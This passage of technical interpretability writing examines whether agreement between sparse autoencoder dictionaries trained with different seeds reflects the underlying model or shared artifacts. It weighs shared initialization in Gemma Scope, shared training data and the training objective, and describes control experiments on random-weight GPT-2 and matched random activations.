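Agreement between dictionaries is evidence about the model only if they could have disagreed. A shared starting point can prevent disagreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, had started from the same seed. They think this probably explains why another group could match latents between neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope. The comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues may have the same weakness. In two of the three matched pairs they give as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs had started from the same weights.

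Two SAEs can also agree because they were trained on the same data. If a model had not been trained on Wikipedia, two SAEs trained on text that includes it might still both learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format. Changing the seed would not reveal that the latent came from the SAEs' training data rather than the model, but training the second SAE on text without Wikipedia might.

The training objective is harder to rule out, because it usually stays the same when the seed, size and data change. If it favours a compound latent such as "red triangle", every run could learn the same compound. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Dorrell proves that for N activations, if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, every local optimum of the ideal L1 problem is as good as the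 best. A dictionary of that size is far too large to train, but it would remove this cause of the differences. In this more extreme case, runs with different seeds could all produce the same dictionary, one that is little more than a list of the training data.

Controls can exclude some of these explanations. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. The stability they found therefore depended on what GPT-2 had learned, not just on the SAE's design. Li paired latents from trained SAEs with latents from SAEs trained on random numbers that had the same variances and correlations as the real activations. Only one of the 5,120 pairs passed the test of having the same effect. Li also sampled 640 latents in each of three settings, and found that 50, 211 and 368 of them passed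 with their partners in all four other seeds. These latents are much less likely to be accidents of one training run, but they could still be compounds that this kind of SAE favours, because all five SAEs in each setting had the same objective and training images.
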